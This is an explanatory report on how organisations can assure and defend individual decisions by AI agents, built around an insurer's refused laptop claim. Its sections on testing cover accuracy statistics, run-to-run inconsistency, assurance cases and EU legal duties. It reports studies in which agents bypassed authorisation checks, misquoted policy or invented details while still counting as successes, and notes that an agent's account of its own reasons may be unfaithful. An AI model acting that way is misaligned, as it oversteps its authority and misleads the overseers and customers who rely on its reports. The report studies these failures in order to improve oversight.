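# Assurance and Defensibility of AI Agent Decisions Beyond Technical Validation

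## What it means to assure and defend an agent's decision

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, such as sending an email, paying a refund or refusing an insurance claim, with limited direction from people. Organisations test agents before giving them this work, and a good test shows how often the agent decides correctly. But a customer whose claim the agent refused asks only about that claim, and a regulator, an auditor, a court or the organisation's own managers may also ask about a single decision. A challenge is any such demand to justify a decision.

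To meet a challenge, the organisation needs both assurance and defensibility. Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about the agent, based on evidence that someone other than the claim's author can check. Defensibility is the ability to show, when somebody challenges a particular decision, what happened, under what rule and authority, and why.

### Agents, harnesses and decisions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) found no consensus on the definition of an agent when it wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It instead described common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. Most of the agents that organisations are now adopting are built around a large language model, a program that produces text.

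A model's text cannot change an insurer's database by itself. *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a paper on agents that run statistical software, describes how the text leads to action. The model names an action in a fixed format (a tool call), and a surrounding program, called the harness, carries it out. The harness gathers the standing instructions and tool descriptions, sends them to the model, and runs the tool calls that come back, within the permissions the user has granted. A run is one pass from the first instruction to the final answer.

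The harness also records what happens during the run, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts this function at the centre of its definition of a harness. The software that carried out a disputed action has therefore usually written the only record of it.

How much an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which its tools and permissions determine. Its autonomy is its freedom to choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. With the most human involvement, a person reviews and approves every action. With less, a person approves only significant or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. With the least, the agent completes its task alone, and people may review its actions afterwards.

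Suppose a customer asks an insurer to pay for a stolen laptop. The insurer's AI agent retrieves the date of the theft and the date the customer reported it, which are 34 days apart. The insurer's policy gives customers 30 days to report a theft, so the agent makes a tool call that marks the claim as refused, and the customer gets a letter and no money. The decision is both the agent's conclusion that the claim fails and the tool call that carries it out.

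*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) uses "decision" more narrowly, reserving decision records for matters that can't be settled by inspection or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. On that view, counting to 34 needs only an ordinary event log. But if the customer was in hospital for a week and the policy excuses delay "for good reason", a person or system has to judge whether the excuse applies, and that judgment needs its own record. However, customers also challenge mechanical refusals, for instance because a date is wrong, so the wider sense is more useful for anyone who has to answer complaints.

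The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also favours a broad meaning of "decision" in its draft guidance, according to the law firm Wiggin. But the special rules on automated decisions apply only where a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and no human was meaningfully involved, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*.

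### Technical validation

Technical validation means testing an agent, before or during use, against cases with known answers or measurable targets. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, describes the usual method. A task is one test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Testers run each task several times because the same agent can behave differently from one run to the next. A grader, which may be code, another language model or a person, then scores the result. Code is fast and consistent, but it can fail a good answer that takes an unexpected form. Human experts judge better but cost more.

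Testers can grade what the agent wrote or what it changed, and the two may differ. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. The insurer might test its agent on several hundred old claims on which experienced staff agree. The grader would check the status of each claim in a copy of the claims system, and perhaps the wording of the letter.

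This kind of testing catches faults before they reach customers. It also shows when a change to the agent has broken something that used to work, which is why teams keep a set of tasks that the agent should pass nearly every time. It tracks error rates on a fixed set of cases and lets a team compare a new model with the old one in days, where a team without tests may need weeks. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about an unusual case, but they have to agree on an answer to write a test for it. A dated set of tests is therefore some evidence of what the organisation meant its agent to do, which auditors may value more than engineers do. However, the score covers only the test cases, which probably did not include the stolen laptop.

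### Four terms that people often run together

A UK cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, separates three activities: testing generates evidence, evaluation interprets it in context, and assurance gives confidence that a system is safe, fair and accountable. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, adopts an international standard's definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. According to its notes, people usually obtain assurance for a set of specific claims, using methods that generate credible evidence. The claim "In March, a person approved every refusal above £1,000" is specific enough to check, unlike "Our claims agent is trustworthy".

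The NIST definition doesn't specify who does the checking. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) accepts that developers and deployers can assure their own systems, but gives outside firms a particularly important role because they can verify quality independently. Customers and regulators have good reason to want at least the possibility of an outside check, since they otherwise can't tell whether a confident assessment is sound. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses its central term, "auditable claim", for a claim that an outsider can test against records, unlike a safety case, which is a developer's own argument that its system is safe.

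Defensibility concerns the single decision, and an organisation can have either assurance or defensibility without the other. The insurer might have strong evidence that its agent follows the 30-day policy in 99% of cases, but be unable to say what happened to the laptop claim because nobody kept the dates the agent retrieved. Or it might have a complete file on that claim but not know how the agent performs overall.

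In the technical sense used here, a defensible decision need not be a reasonable one, as it would be in ordinary speech. Brandes separates the quality of a decision record from the merits of the decision, and points out that a good record of a wrong decision allows a reviewer to find the error. The organisation can then admit and correct a mistake that it might not otherwise know it had made.

Auditability and accountability come into view once an action has gone wrong. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, imagine an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later the recipient complains that the message gave away details that should have stayed private. Someone must then work out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. For these authors:

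- accountability is the goal, which an organisation reaches when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and can assign responsibility for violations;
- auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, namely that it leaves enough trustworthy evidence (they break this down into five conditions);
- auditing is the work of reconstructing the behaviour and checking it.

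The evidence has to cover actions that matter under a policy, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handoffs between agents. It does not have to include a trace of every calculation inside the model.

Their definition of accountability requires less than the one common in political science. Brandes quotes Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An auditor could satisfy the first definition by tracing the email to a particular component, even if nobody had to answer for the email. A software component cannot be fined or dismissed, which is a practical reason for IMDA's position that humans must remain accountable for what agents do.

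### Explanation and justification

When a customer asks why the insurer refused the claim, the answer can be an explanation or a justification. A faithful explanation states what caused the decision: "The agent refused the claim because the report date it retrieved was 34 days after the theft." A justification shows why the decision was right under the applicable rule: "The refusal was correct because the policy allows 30 days and the customer took 34."

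The two sentences sound alike because in this case the agent did what it should. Suppose instead that the agent had refused because of the customer's postcode, and would have refused even if the customer had reported on day 5. The justification would still hold, since the report was late under the policy. But it would be false as an explanation, and would hide a fault that affects other customers in the same area. "The agent refused because of the postcode" would be a faithful explanation, but it would not justify the decision. An agent asked for its reasons gives a self-report, which may not be faithful.

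*Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) argued that methods for exposing an algorithm's logic do not specifically reveal whether it followed the relevant rules. Someone still has to compare the explanation with the legal framework, and the explanation may be too inaccurate or too coarse for that. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that errors sometimes originate outside the model. If a clerk typed the wrong report date, a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning will repeat the wrong date, so the customer needs to see the date itself.

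That paper also distinguishes grounds for contesting a decision from recourse, which is what a person could change to get a better result. "Report thefts sooner" may be sound advice for future claims, but it doesn't help the customer show that the insurer was wrong about this one.

### What a challenger asks

The questions in a challenge differ with who is asking, but six of them cover most of the ground.

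| Question | What would answer it for the refused claim |
|---|---|
| Which system and version decided? | The model, its instructions and the harness, as they stood that day |
| On what data? | The two dates the agent retrieved, and where they came from |
| Under what rule? | The 30-day policy in the version then in force, and how the agent applied it |
| By whose authority? | The manager who allowed the agent to refuse claims of this size, and anyone who approved this refusal |
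| Why? | What in fact produced the refusal, and why the policy supports it |
| How can someone correct it? | Where the customer can object, on what grounds, and who can reopen the claim |

The first question has several parts because, as Anthropic notes, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. An insurer that logs only the model's name omits the harness, which also contributed to the decision.

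Brandes proposes testing such a list by removing one answer and seeing what a reader can no longer do. Without the rule, for example, the customer cannot argue that the insurer misapplied it, and without the authority, nobody can argue that the agent exceeded its powers. Brandes arrives at ten questions this way. Several go beyond the six above, including what the decision does not establish and whether anyone can repeat it from the same material. The first of these matters because a later reader who sees "claim refused" on the file might take it for a finding of fraud, when the refusal establishes only that the customer reported late. Brandes does not present the ten as the only possible division, and he wrote them with his own existing record format in mind.

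### Compliant governance and governance that can be proved

ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors and governance specialists, argues in a 2026 blog post that having an AI policy and completing the required assessments does not mean an organisation can assure and defend its agents' decisions, though many organisations would say it does. ISACA treats compliance as specific to a point in time. A completed data protection assessment, a signed vendor contract or a published policy shows that a choice had support when someone made it, but not what the system is doing now.

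The ISACA post describes three levels of governance. "Good" governance has policies, defined roles, risk assessments and periodic monitoring. "Great" governance puts these into practice, with a real inventory of AI systems and continuous monitoring. "Defensible" governance can prove that the arrangements held "for this one decision, on this one day". The post suggests asking an organisation to produce the evidence for a single AI decision, and says that confidence starts to diminish at that point. The evidence would cover the system and version, the relevant inputs, who approved the use, which controls and monitoring applied, and who owned the outcome.

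The post offers professional opinion and reports no data on how many organisations sit at each level or fail the exercise. Its ladder is also questionable, because a small firm with one agent, a full log and a named approver might defend a given refusal better than a bank with a large governance programme. The advice to gather evidence as events happen has firmer support from an independent argument. As Brandes observes, a reader cannot tell a record written after the event from a rationalisation, even if the record is accurate.

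Several kinds of evidence bear on whether organisations can answer a challenger's questions. Formal proofs can show what a given set of records could never establish. Legal texts state what an organisation owes to the people its decisions affect, and records of court cases and inquiries show what happened when organisations could not meet those obligations, although disputes that get that far are unlikely to be typical. Measurements of agent software show what the logs contain. Experiments can test whether agents describe their own work truthfully and whether human reviewers notice errors, under conditions that researchers chose. Surveys collect what organisations say they document, and studies of audits show how much an outsider manages to check.

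## What test results can and cannot establish about one decision

Suppose the hypothetical insurer in the laptop example uses its agent to decide 50,000 claims a year. Before launch, staff tested the agent on 1,000 old claims, and its decisions matched an answer key written by experienced colleagues in 980 of them. When the customer with the stolen laptop complains, a manager can truthfully reply that the agent is 98% accurate, but the customer still doesn't know whether it was right to refuse this claim.

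### From an average to one refusal

The 98% score comes from 1,000 claims that the insurer has already settled, but the manager is applying it to the next 50,000. NIST's guidance on evaluation statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is the score on the test questions, and generalized accuracy, which is the score the system would get on the larger population of similar questions.

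The insurer can use the agent's test accuracy to estimate its accuracy in use if the insurer chose the test claims at random from the kind of claims the agent will meet. With 980 of 1,000 test decisions right, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. Wilson's method, which suits proportions close to 100%, gives a 95% interval of about 96.9% to 98.7%. Over a year, that range implies between 650 and 1,530 wrong decisions.

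Suppose the agent refused 100 of the test claims and 15 of those refusals were wrong. Those errors may mostly affect one group of customers.

| Agent's decision | Test claims | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Refuse | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

A customer whose claim the agent refuses therefore faces a 15% chance that the refusal is wrong, even though the agent is 98% accurate overall. Overall accuracy is high because the agent pays most claims and rarely does so by mistake. But customers seldom challenge a payment, so nearly all challenges will concern refusals, where the error rate is higher. If the agent also refuses one claim in ten in real use, the insurer will send out 5,000 refusals a year, and about 750 of them will be wrong. The 15% error rate is a loose estimate because it rests on only 100 refused claims, and its 95% interval runs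 from about 9% to 23%.

The insurer could divide the refusals further. Perhaps 80 of them depended only on counting days, and the agent got 3 of those wrong, or 4%. The other 20 depended on whether the customer had a good reason for reporting late, and the agent got 12 of those wrong, or 60%. A customer who was in hospital would want to know the second figure, but it is based on only 20 claims, so the interval is now 39% to 78%. Each narrower group resembles the customer's case more closely but contains fewer claims. The insurer may also put the claim in the wrong group, for instance if the agent overlooked the hospital letter and the file shows a simple late report.

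A single claim is the narrowest possible group, and it has no useful error rate. The decision to refuse it was either right or wrong under the policy, and someone has to read the claim file to find out which.

Real evaluations of agents have the same problem with averages. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored methods for auditing agents, including methods that read an agent's configuration before it runs and flag any permission its task doesn't need. It used 1,187 configurations from six sources and measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real faults that the method flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so false alarms and misses both lower it, and a perfect score is 1.

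One of the methods, a scanner that combines five simple rules, scored 0.654 on all the configurations together. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reran the test and reported the scores by source, next to those of a trivial method that flags every permission.

| Source of configurations | Scanner | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| crewai | 0.448 | 0.388 |
| sweagent | 0.570 | 0.574 |
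| mcp | 0.644 | 0.654 |
| synthetic | 0.842 | 0.763 |
| injecagent | 0.961 | 0.750 |
| All six together | 0.654 | 0.601 |

The scanner's pooled score is 0.654, but its scores on individual sources range from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two sources it does slightly worse than flagging everything. The highest score, on injecagent, is also the least trustworthy, because the permission the task needs always comes first in that source's lists. When Zhao and colleagues checked their own data, they found that a rule based only on list order identified all 510 surplus permissions there with no false alarms. A high score on that source therefore may not reflect any ability to recognise excessive permissions. A buyer who saw only the pooled score could not detect this problem or tell which of the six sources most resembles the buyer's own agents.

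### Whether the tested agent made the decision

One combination of model, instructions, tools and harness produced the 980 correct answers. Insurers often change these parts. Someone rewords an instruction, the claims system gets a new date field, or the model's supplier releases a new version. After any such change, the old score is evidence about a different agent, although probably a similar one.

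A new version of a model can be worse than the old one at a given job. The AI data company Toloka found that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the same tasks, with the same tools, grading and visible settings. Toloka collected the two sets of results at different times, so it could not rule out hidden changes on the supplier's side. That uncertainty is also a problem for an insurer, which sees no more of the supplier's systems than Toloka did. The finding comes from one vendor's blog and does not show how often newer models do worse.

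Small changes around the model can also affect results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In one of them, τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers also altered details that should make no difference, such as the names of data fields and the format of dates. Most models still performed well. The Princeton group's results page for one of the strongest, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives a score of 0.919 for this kind of change, meaning the agent kept about 92% of its normal accuracy. The 8% loss could lead to expensive errors if an agent's job is to calculate the time between two dates.

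An insurer can close much of this gap by recording which model, tool descriptions and controls were in place for each run and comparing them with those it tested. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats "the deployed agent is the one we documented" as a claim that needs this evidence. The comparison requires a record from the day of the refusal, which earlier testing cannot supply.

### The same claim on a second run

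An agent may also decide the same claim differently on different runs. Suppose it gives its usual answer on a certain claim 90% of the time, and each run is independent. The chance that eight runs all give the usual answer is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If eight customers sent in claims with identical facts, there would be a 57% chance that they didn't all get the same decision.

This happens partly because language models choose their words with some randomness. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed, but outcomes still varied. The remaining causes include tiny rounding differences inside the computer and the number of other requests the supplier's servers are handling, which an insurer can neither control nor reconstruct afterwards.

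*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) is the study from that year that most closely resembles the work of a claims department. GPT-5.4 decided which of 1,131 research records to keep for a literature review, then repeated the task under nominally identical conditions. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, the first run kept 261 and the second kept 262. But the two runs disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records, including 29 that belonged. A manager who compared only the totals would miss that the decision on those 94 records depended on the run.

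More recent models also contradict themselves when they draw conclusions from data. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged whether financial returns in artificial data were predictable. Each agent was given 20 samples that contained no real pattern and analysed each one three times. All three conclusions matched on 80% of the samples for Opus, 85% for Sol, 70% for Terra and 45% for Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model. With only 20 samples, the order of the models may be due to chance, but even Sol reached conflicting conclusions on three of them.

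Rabanser and colleagues measured the same property with a score they call outcome consistency. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The final score is the average over all tasks. The score falls quickly when outcomes vary. An agent that approves an identical refund request on 3 runs out of 5, the paper's example, scores only 0.04 on that task.

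GPT-5.5 scored 0.829 for consistency on the airline tasks, and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the earlier model 0.795. Consistency barely changed between the two, while accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5%. Each of the 26 tasks can lower the consistency score by at most 1/26, so these scores imply mixed results on at least 5 tasks for GPT-5.5 and at least 6 for GPT-5.2. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

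In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models from 2025 on τ-bench four times per task. On the retail tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of runs. It succeeded at least once on 92% of the tasks but all four times on only 58%, so about a third of the tasks produced both successes and failures. If every task had been equally difficult, GPT-5 would have succeeded all four times on only 39% of them (0.79⁴). The actual figure of 58% suggests that the agent handles some tasks dependably and is close to guessing on others. An insurer could find out which of its claims its agent handles unreliably by running its test set several times, which costs money but needs no new answer key.

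Some variation between runs is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) analysed 1,140 runs by six older models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. On a scale where 1 means identical, agreement between runs averaged 0.87 for the order in which agents used their tools and 0.69 for the details they passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates. Combinations of model and task with a more consistent tool order were correct 90% of the time, against 61% for the less consistent ones. Differences in the details did not predict errors, because many were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice". Vague requests lowered the agreement on details from 0.72 to 0.52. Vague policy terms like "for good reason" may have a similar effect, although Yagubyan did not test insurance rules.

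*ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on planning and optimisation problems and found that its pass rates varied only modestly; the largest standard deviation was 0.065. The totals in the literature review were also steady. An insurer can reasonably rely on a stable average when it sets aside money for mistakes, but it can't infer from that average that each customer would get the same decision twice.

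Inconsistency also limits the defence of rerunning a disputed claim to show that the agent still refuses it. If the agent refuses such claims on 60% of runs, a single rerun has a 60% chance of matching the original refusal. Twenty reruns would give a fair idea of how the agent treats that claim now, and if it paid on half of them, the insurer should probably reopen the case. But the reruns would not show what the agent read and did on the day it refused the claim.

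### What the answer key leaves out

A test has construct validity if it measures what people want to know. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. For example, accuracy on textbook algebra questions is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. The insurer's answer key is what experienced staff decided on old claims, so its criterion is agreement with those staff. The construct is whether the agent decides correctly under the policy. If the staff shared a bad habit, the agent can agree with them and still be wrong.

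Benchmark designers in general face this difficulty. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and warned that tests weakly linked to what they are supposed to measure lead to poorly supported claims and misdirected policy. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

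NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft, numbered AI 200-2, meant to help organisations design tests around their own purposes. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It was open for public comment until October 6, 2026. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* quotes its statement that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". In the draft's four-stage method, an organisation starts from its objectives and then assembles tests and tools that produce data on the concepts it cares about. For the insurer, one such concept might be whether customers with good excuses get a fair hearing, which its 1,000 old claims may hardly cover. The framework applies to agents as well as simpler systems, but it is designed to show how a system performs and what effects it has, so a good result would still be about the system as a whole.

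Answer keys also contain mistakes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Some of the insurer's 20 apparent errors could also be errors in the key. Keeping only the old claims on which all staff agree introduces a less obvious bias. It reduces errors in the key, but it removes the difficult claims that customers are most likely to dispute.

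Suppose now that the key is perfect and says "refuse" for the laptop claim. The agent's answer matches, so the grader marks it correct. It would do so even if:

- no manager had ever authorised the agent to refuse claims of that size;
- the agent had skipped a step that the insurer requires, such as asking the customer to explain the delay;
- the refusal had really depended on the customer's postcode.

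Cao and colleagues looked for hidden faults of this kind in the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. They compared what the agent retrieved, what it did, what it told the customer and what the policy required. They failed any run in which the agent bypassed an authorisation check, misquoted the policy or invented a detail, even if the final booking or refund was right. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successes contained a violation. Once they excluded these runs, no model completed more than 24% of tasks properly on all four attempts.

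The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested. When the researchers reviewed 131 cases by hand, they found distinctive faults in each model, but also defects in the benchmark, such as tasks that left out legitimate solutions. Some of the violations would also matter little to a customer. Still, even by the lowest figure, more than a quarter of correct outcomes involved a procedural fault, which a grader that checks only outcomes would miss.

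People who run regulated work have reached a similar view from experience. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 specialists from drug development, clinical research and AI computing, who held that checking outputs in isolation is not enough to assess an agent. One of the paper's examples is choosing hospitals for a clinical trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves each hospital's recruitment history, but the handover between them omits the hospital's current capacity, so the ranking looks plausible but is misleading. Most of the paper's authors work for companies that develop drugs, run trials or sell AI hardware, so they have an interest in a method that lets such agents into use. If anything, this makes their doubts about output testing more credible.

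An agent asked to justify its answer may also give a different justification each time. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put 44 questions about one scientific paper to the same model in eight separate runs, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means the same. Factual answers, such as the publication reference, scored 0.921, while answers that had to give a justification scored 0.551. The gap overstates the disagreement, because longer answers vary more in wording and two differently worded justifications can make the same point. But an insurer that asks its agent months later why it refused a claim should expect a newly composed answer.

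### Building an argument for one refusal

Engineers face a comparable problem when they have to show that an aircraft or a medical device is safe, because no single test establishes it. They often write an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a main claim into smaller claims and ties each one to evidence. *CoDefeater* (2024) points out that in most such arguments the smaller claims support the main claim without guaranteeing it. Engineers therefore look for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail.

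*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes, which would make the claim fail even if the wind measurement at ground level were accurate.

Two kinds of defeater can weaken an argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a police report showing that the customer reported the theft on day 20. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the discovery that the insurer tested an older version of the agent. In the second case, the refusal may still be right, but the test results no longer help to show that it is.

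*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains how Assurance 2.0, a method from the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, handles defeaters. Whoever writes the case must either refute a defeater or accept it and change the argument or the system. Until they do, the affected claim and every claim above it, up to the main one, count as unsupported. They may accept some defeaters as residual doubts, but they have to say so.

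The method also works for a single refusal. The main claim, "this refusal was defensible", breaks down into six smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | A possible defeater | Does testing support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tested version of the agent made the decision | The supplier updated the model after the tests | Partly: test files identify the tested version, but only a record of the run shows which version decided |
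| The facts were accurate | A clerk typed the wrong report date | Partly: tests show how often the agent reads dates correctly, but not whether this date was true |
| The agent applied the right rule | The policy excuses delay caused by illness | Yes, as a rate: tests show how often the agent applies the policy correctly |
| The agent had authority to refuse | The manager had only allowed it to refuse smaller claims | No: tests can check that the agent stays under a limit, but not that anyone approved the limit |
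| The stated reasons were the true ones | The customer's postcode decided the outcome | Slightly: changing the postcode and rerunning the claim can reveal an influence, but not what happened on the original run |
| The customer had a working appeal | Nobody with power to reopen claims reads the complaints | No |

Testing supports the third claim best, but even there it provides only a rate. To show that the agent applied the right rule to the laptop, the insurer needs the policy wording in force that day and the two dates. A person can then check the 34-day count in a minute, so the 98% figure adds almost nothing. The error rate matters more for a claim that depends on judgment, because a reviewer may be unable to settle the question from the file.

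The six claims also don't combine into one number. An insurer can't average a 98% test score with a missing approval and call the refusal mostly defensible. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's similar argument that confidence in an assurance case cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

Assurance cases have critics, including some people who build them. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and describe current practice with defeaters, or objections to a case, as largely ad hoc, with inconsistent tracking and poor documentation. They warn that an organisation can game the process and project false confidence. It might refute a dozen weak objections and leave out the one that matters, and an outsider who sees only the finished case can't tell how thoroughly anyone looked for objections. They propose a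 standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, why, and how the team resolved it. They have tried the card on two systems but have not yet studied whether it helps reviewers.

Nobody will pay for a new assurance case for each of 5,000 refusals a year. But the argument has the same structure every time, so the insurer could write it once, have someone outside the team challenge it, and then record the evidence that the six claims need for each refusal. The six claims are also incomplete, because a refusal could satisfy all of them and still break a discrimination law that the people who wrote the policy had overlooked.

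### How much the error rate still counts

A defender of the insurer could object that organisations rarely hold human decisions to this standard. Experienced claims handlers make mistakes, treat similar cases differently and forget why they refused a claim. If 25% of the staff's refusals are wrong, then replacing them with an agent whose refusals are wrong 15% of the time protects customers, even if the insurer can't give an argument for each refusal.

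This is a good reason to use the agent, provided that the insurer has measured its staff on the same claims. Many organisations probably haven't, and scoring staff against an answer key that their own colleagues wrote will overstate their accuracy. The comparison helps the insurer choose between the agent and its staff, but it doesn't help a customer whose laptop claim the agent wrongly refused. Organisations also require more of human decisions than the objection implies. A claims handler normally works within a spending limit, puts a name on the file and has a manager who can question the decision. In some settings, the law requires reasons whether a person or a system decides. To support the claims about authority, reasons and appeal, an organisation needs equivalent arrangements for the agent.

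The standard should also depend on what happens after the agent decides. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by members of the group that measured agents' consistency, argues that 90% accuracy may be suitable where a person stays involved but inadequate where the agent acts alone. It adds that, of two agents with the same accuracy, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its operator can identify and send to a person, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

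Error rates are also evidence about a single refusal. A reviewer who knows that 15% of refusals are wrong should take a complaint more seriously than one who knows only the 98% overall accuracy. If the file shows that both dates are right and the customer offers no excuse, the chance of error falls far below 15%. If the file is missing, the 15% may be the best information anyone has. Test results also help show whether the insurer was careful in giving this work to an agent, which a regulator may ask about separately from the laptop claim. They can also guide where to send human reviewers. On the invented figures, people who checked every refusal would read a tenth of the claims and could catch three-quarters of the errors.

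A further objection is that these gaps will close as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic but reply that agents are still far from that point on realistic tasks. Models are improving fast, and the newest may already have narrowed some of the gaps that the 2026 studies measured. Better models would make fewer errors of fact and of rule, so fewer customers would have good grounds to complain. But better models would not establish which version decided a particular claim, who allowed it to refuse, or where the customer can object.

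## Legal duties to explain, record and review

However accurate an agent is, its operator may have a legal duty to give reasons for a decision, keep logs, assign people to oversee the agent or let the customer object. These duties vary with the country, the type of decision and the date. The legal texts show the standard lawmakers have set, but not whether any organisation meets it.

Two EU laws contain many of the relevant duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The AI Act, which the EU is introducing in stages, distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, which uses it. If the insurer in the laptop example buys its claims agent from a software company, the insurer is both the controller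 and the deployer, and the software company is the provider.

### What the EU has postponed

The AI Act's duties on logs and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists product-safety laws, so the high-risk category also covers AI used in products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

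The new dates apply only to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which run from Article 6 to Article 27. Articles 12, 14 and 26 fall within those sections, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX and still applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The amendment did not change the wording of any of the four articles.

| Provision | Main duty | Who owes it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Explain the logic of an automated decision | Controller | Already applies |
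| GDPR Article 22 | Limit fully automated decisions and let people contest them | Controller | Already applies |
| AI Act Article 12 | Build the system so that it can log events | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act Article 14 | Build the system so that people can oversee it | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act Article 26 | Assign overseers, keep logs, inform people | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
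| AI Act Article 86 | Explain a decision based on an Annex III system | Deployer | August 2026 on paper, but perhaps no effect before December 2027 |

Many systems will remain outside the rules even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A vendor that first sells a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* argued that postponement could weaken the law at a critical moment. It is unclear how long an agent could keep this exemption, because suppliers often replace the underlying model and the amendment's preamble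 does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

The laptop agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III covers AI used to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance, but not AI used to handle property claims. The European Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and saw no immediate need to change it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The customer would have to rely on the GDPR and ordinary insurance law.

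### Reasons for the person affected

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Refusing to pay under an insurance contract probably has a legal effect, even when the sum is small.

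When Article 22 applies, a customer who asks is entitled to know that the decision was automated. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 15* page also lists a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The insurer normally has one month to answer. The customer can also ask for their personal data and any available information about where the insurer got it. For the laptop claim, the data would reveal a mistyped report date. Custers and Heijne (2022) describe the right of access as essential for exercising the GDPR's other rights, and it is hard to see how anyone could contest a decision without it.

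The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C‑203/22* (2025) requires an organisation to explain how it used the person's own data to reach the result, so a general leaflet on how the agent handles claims would not be enough.

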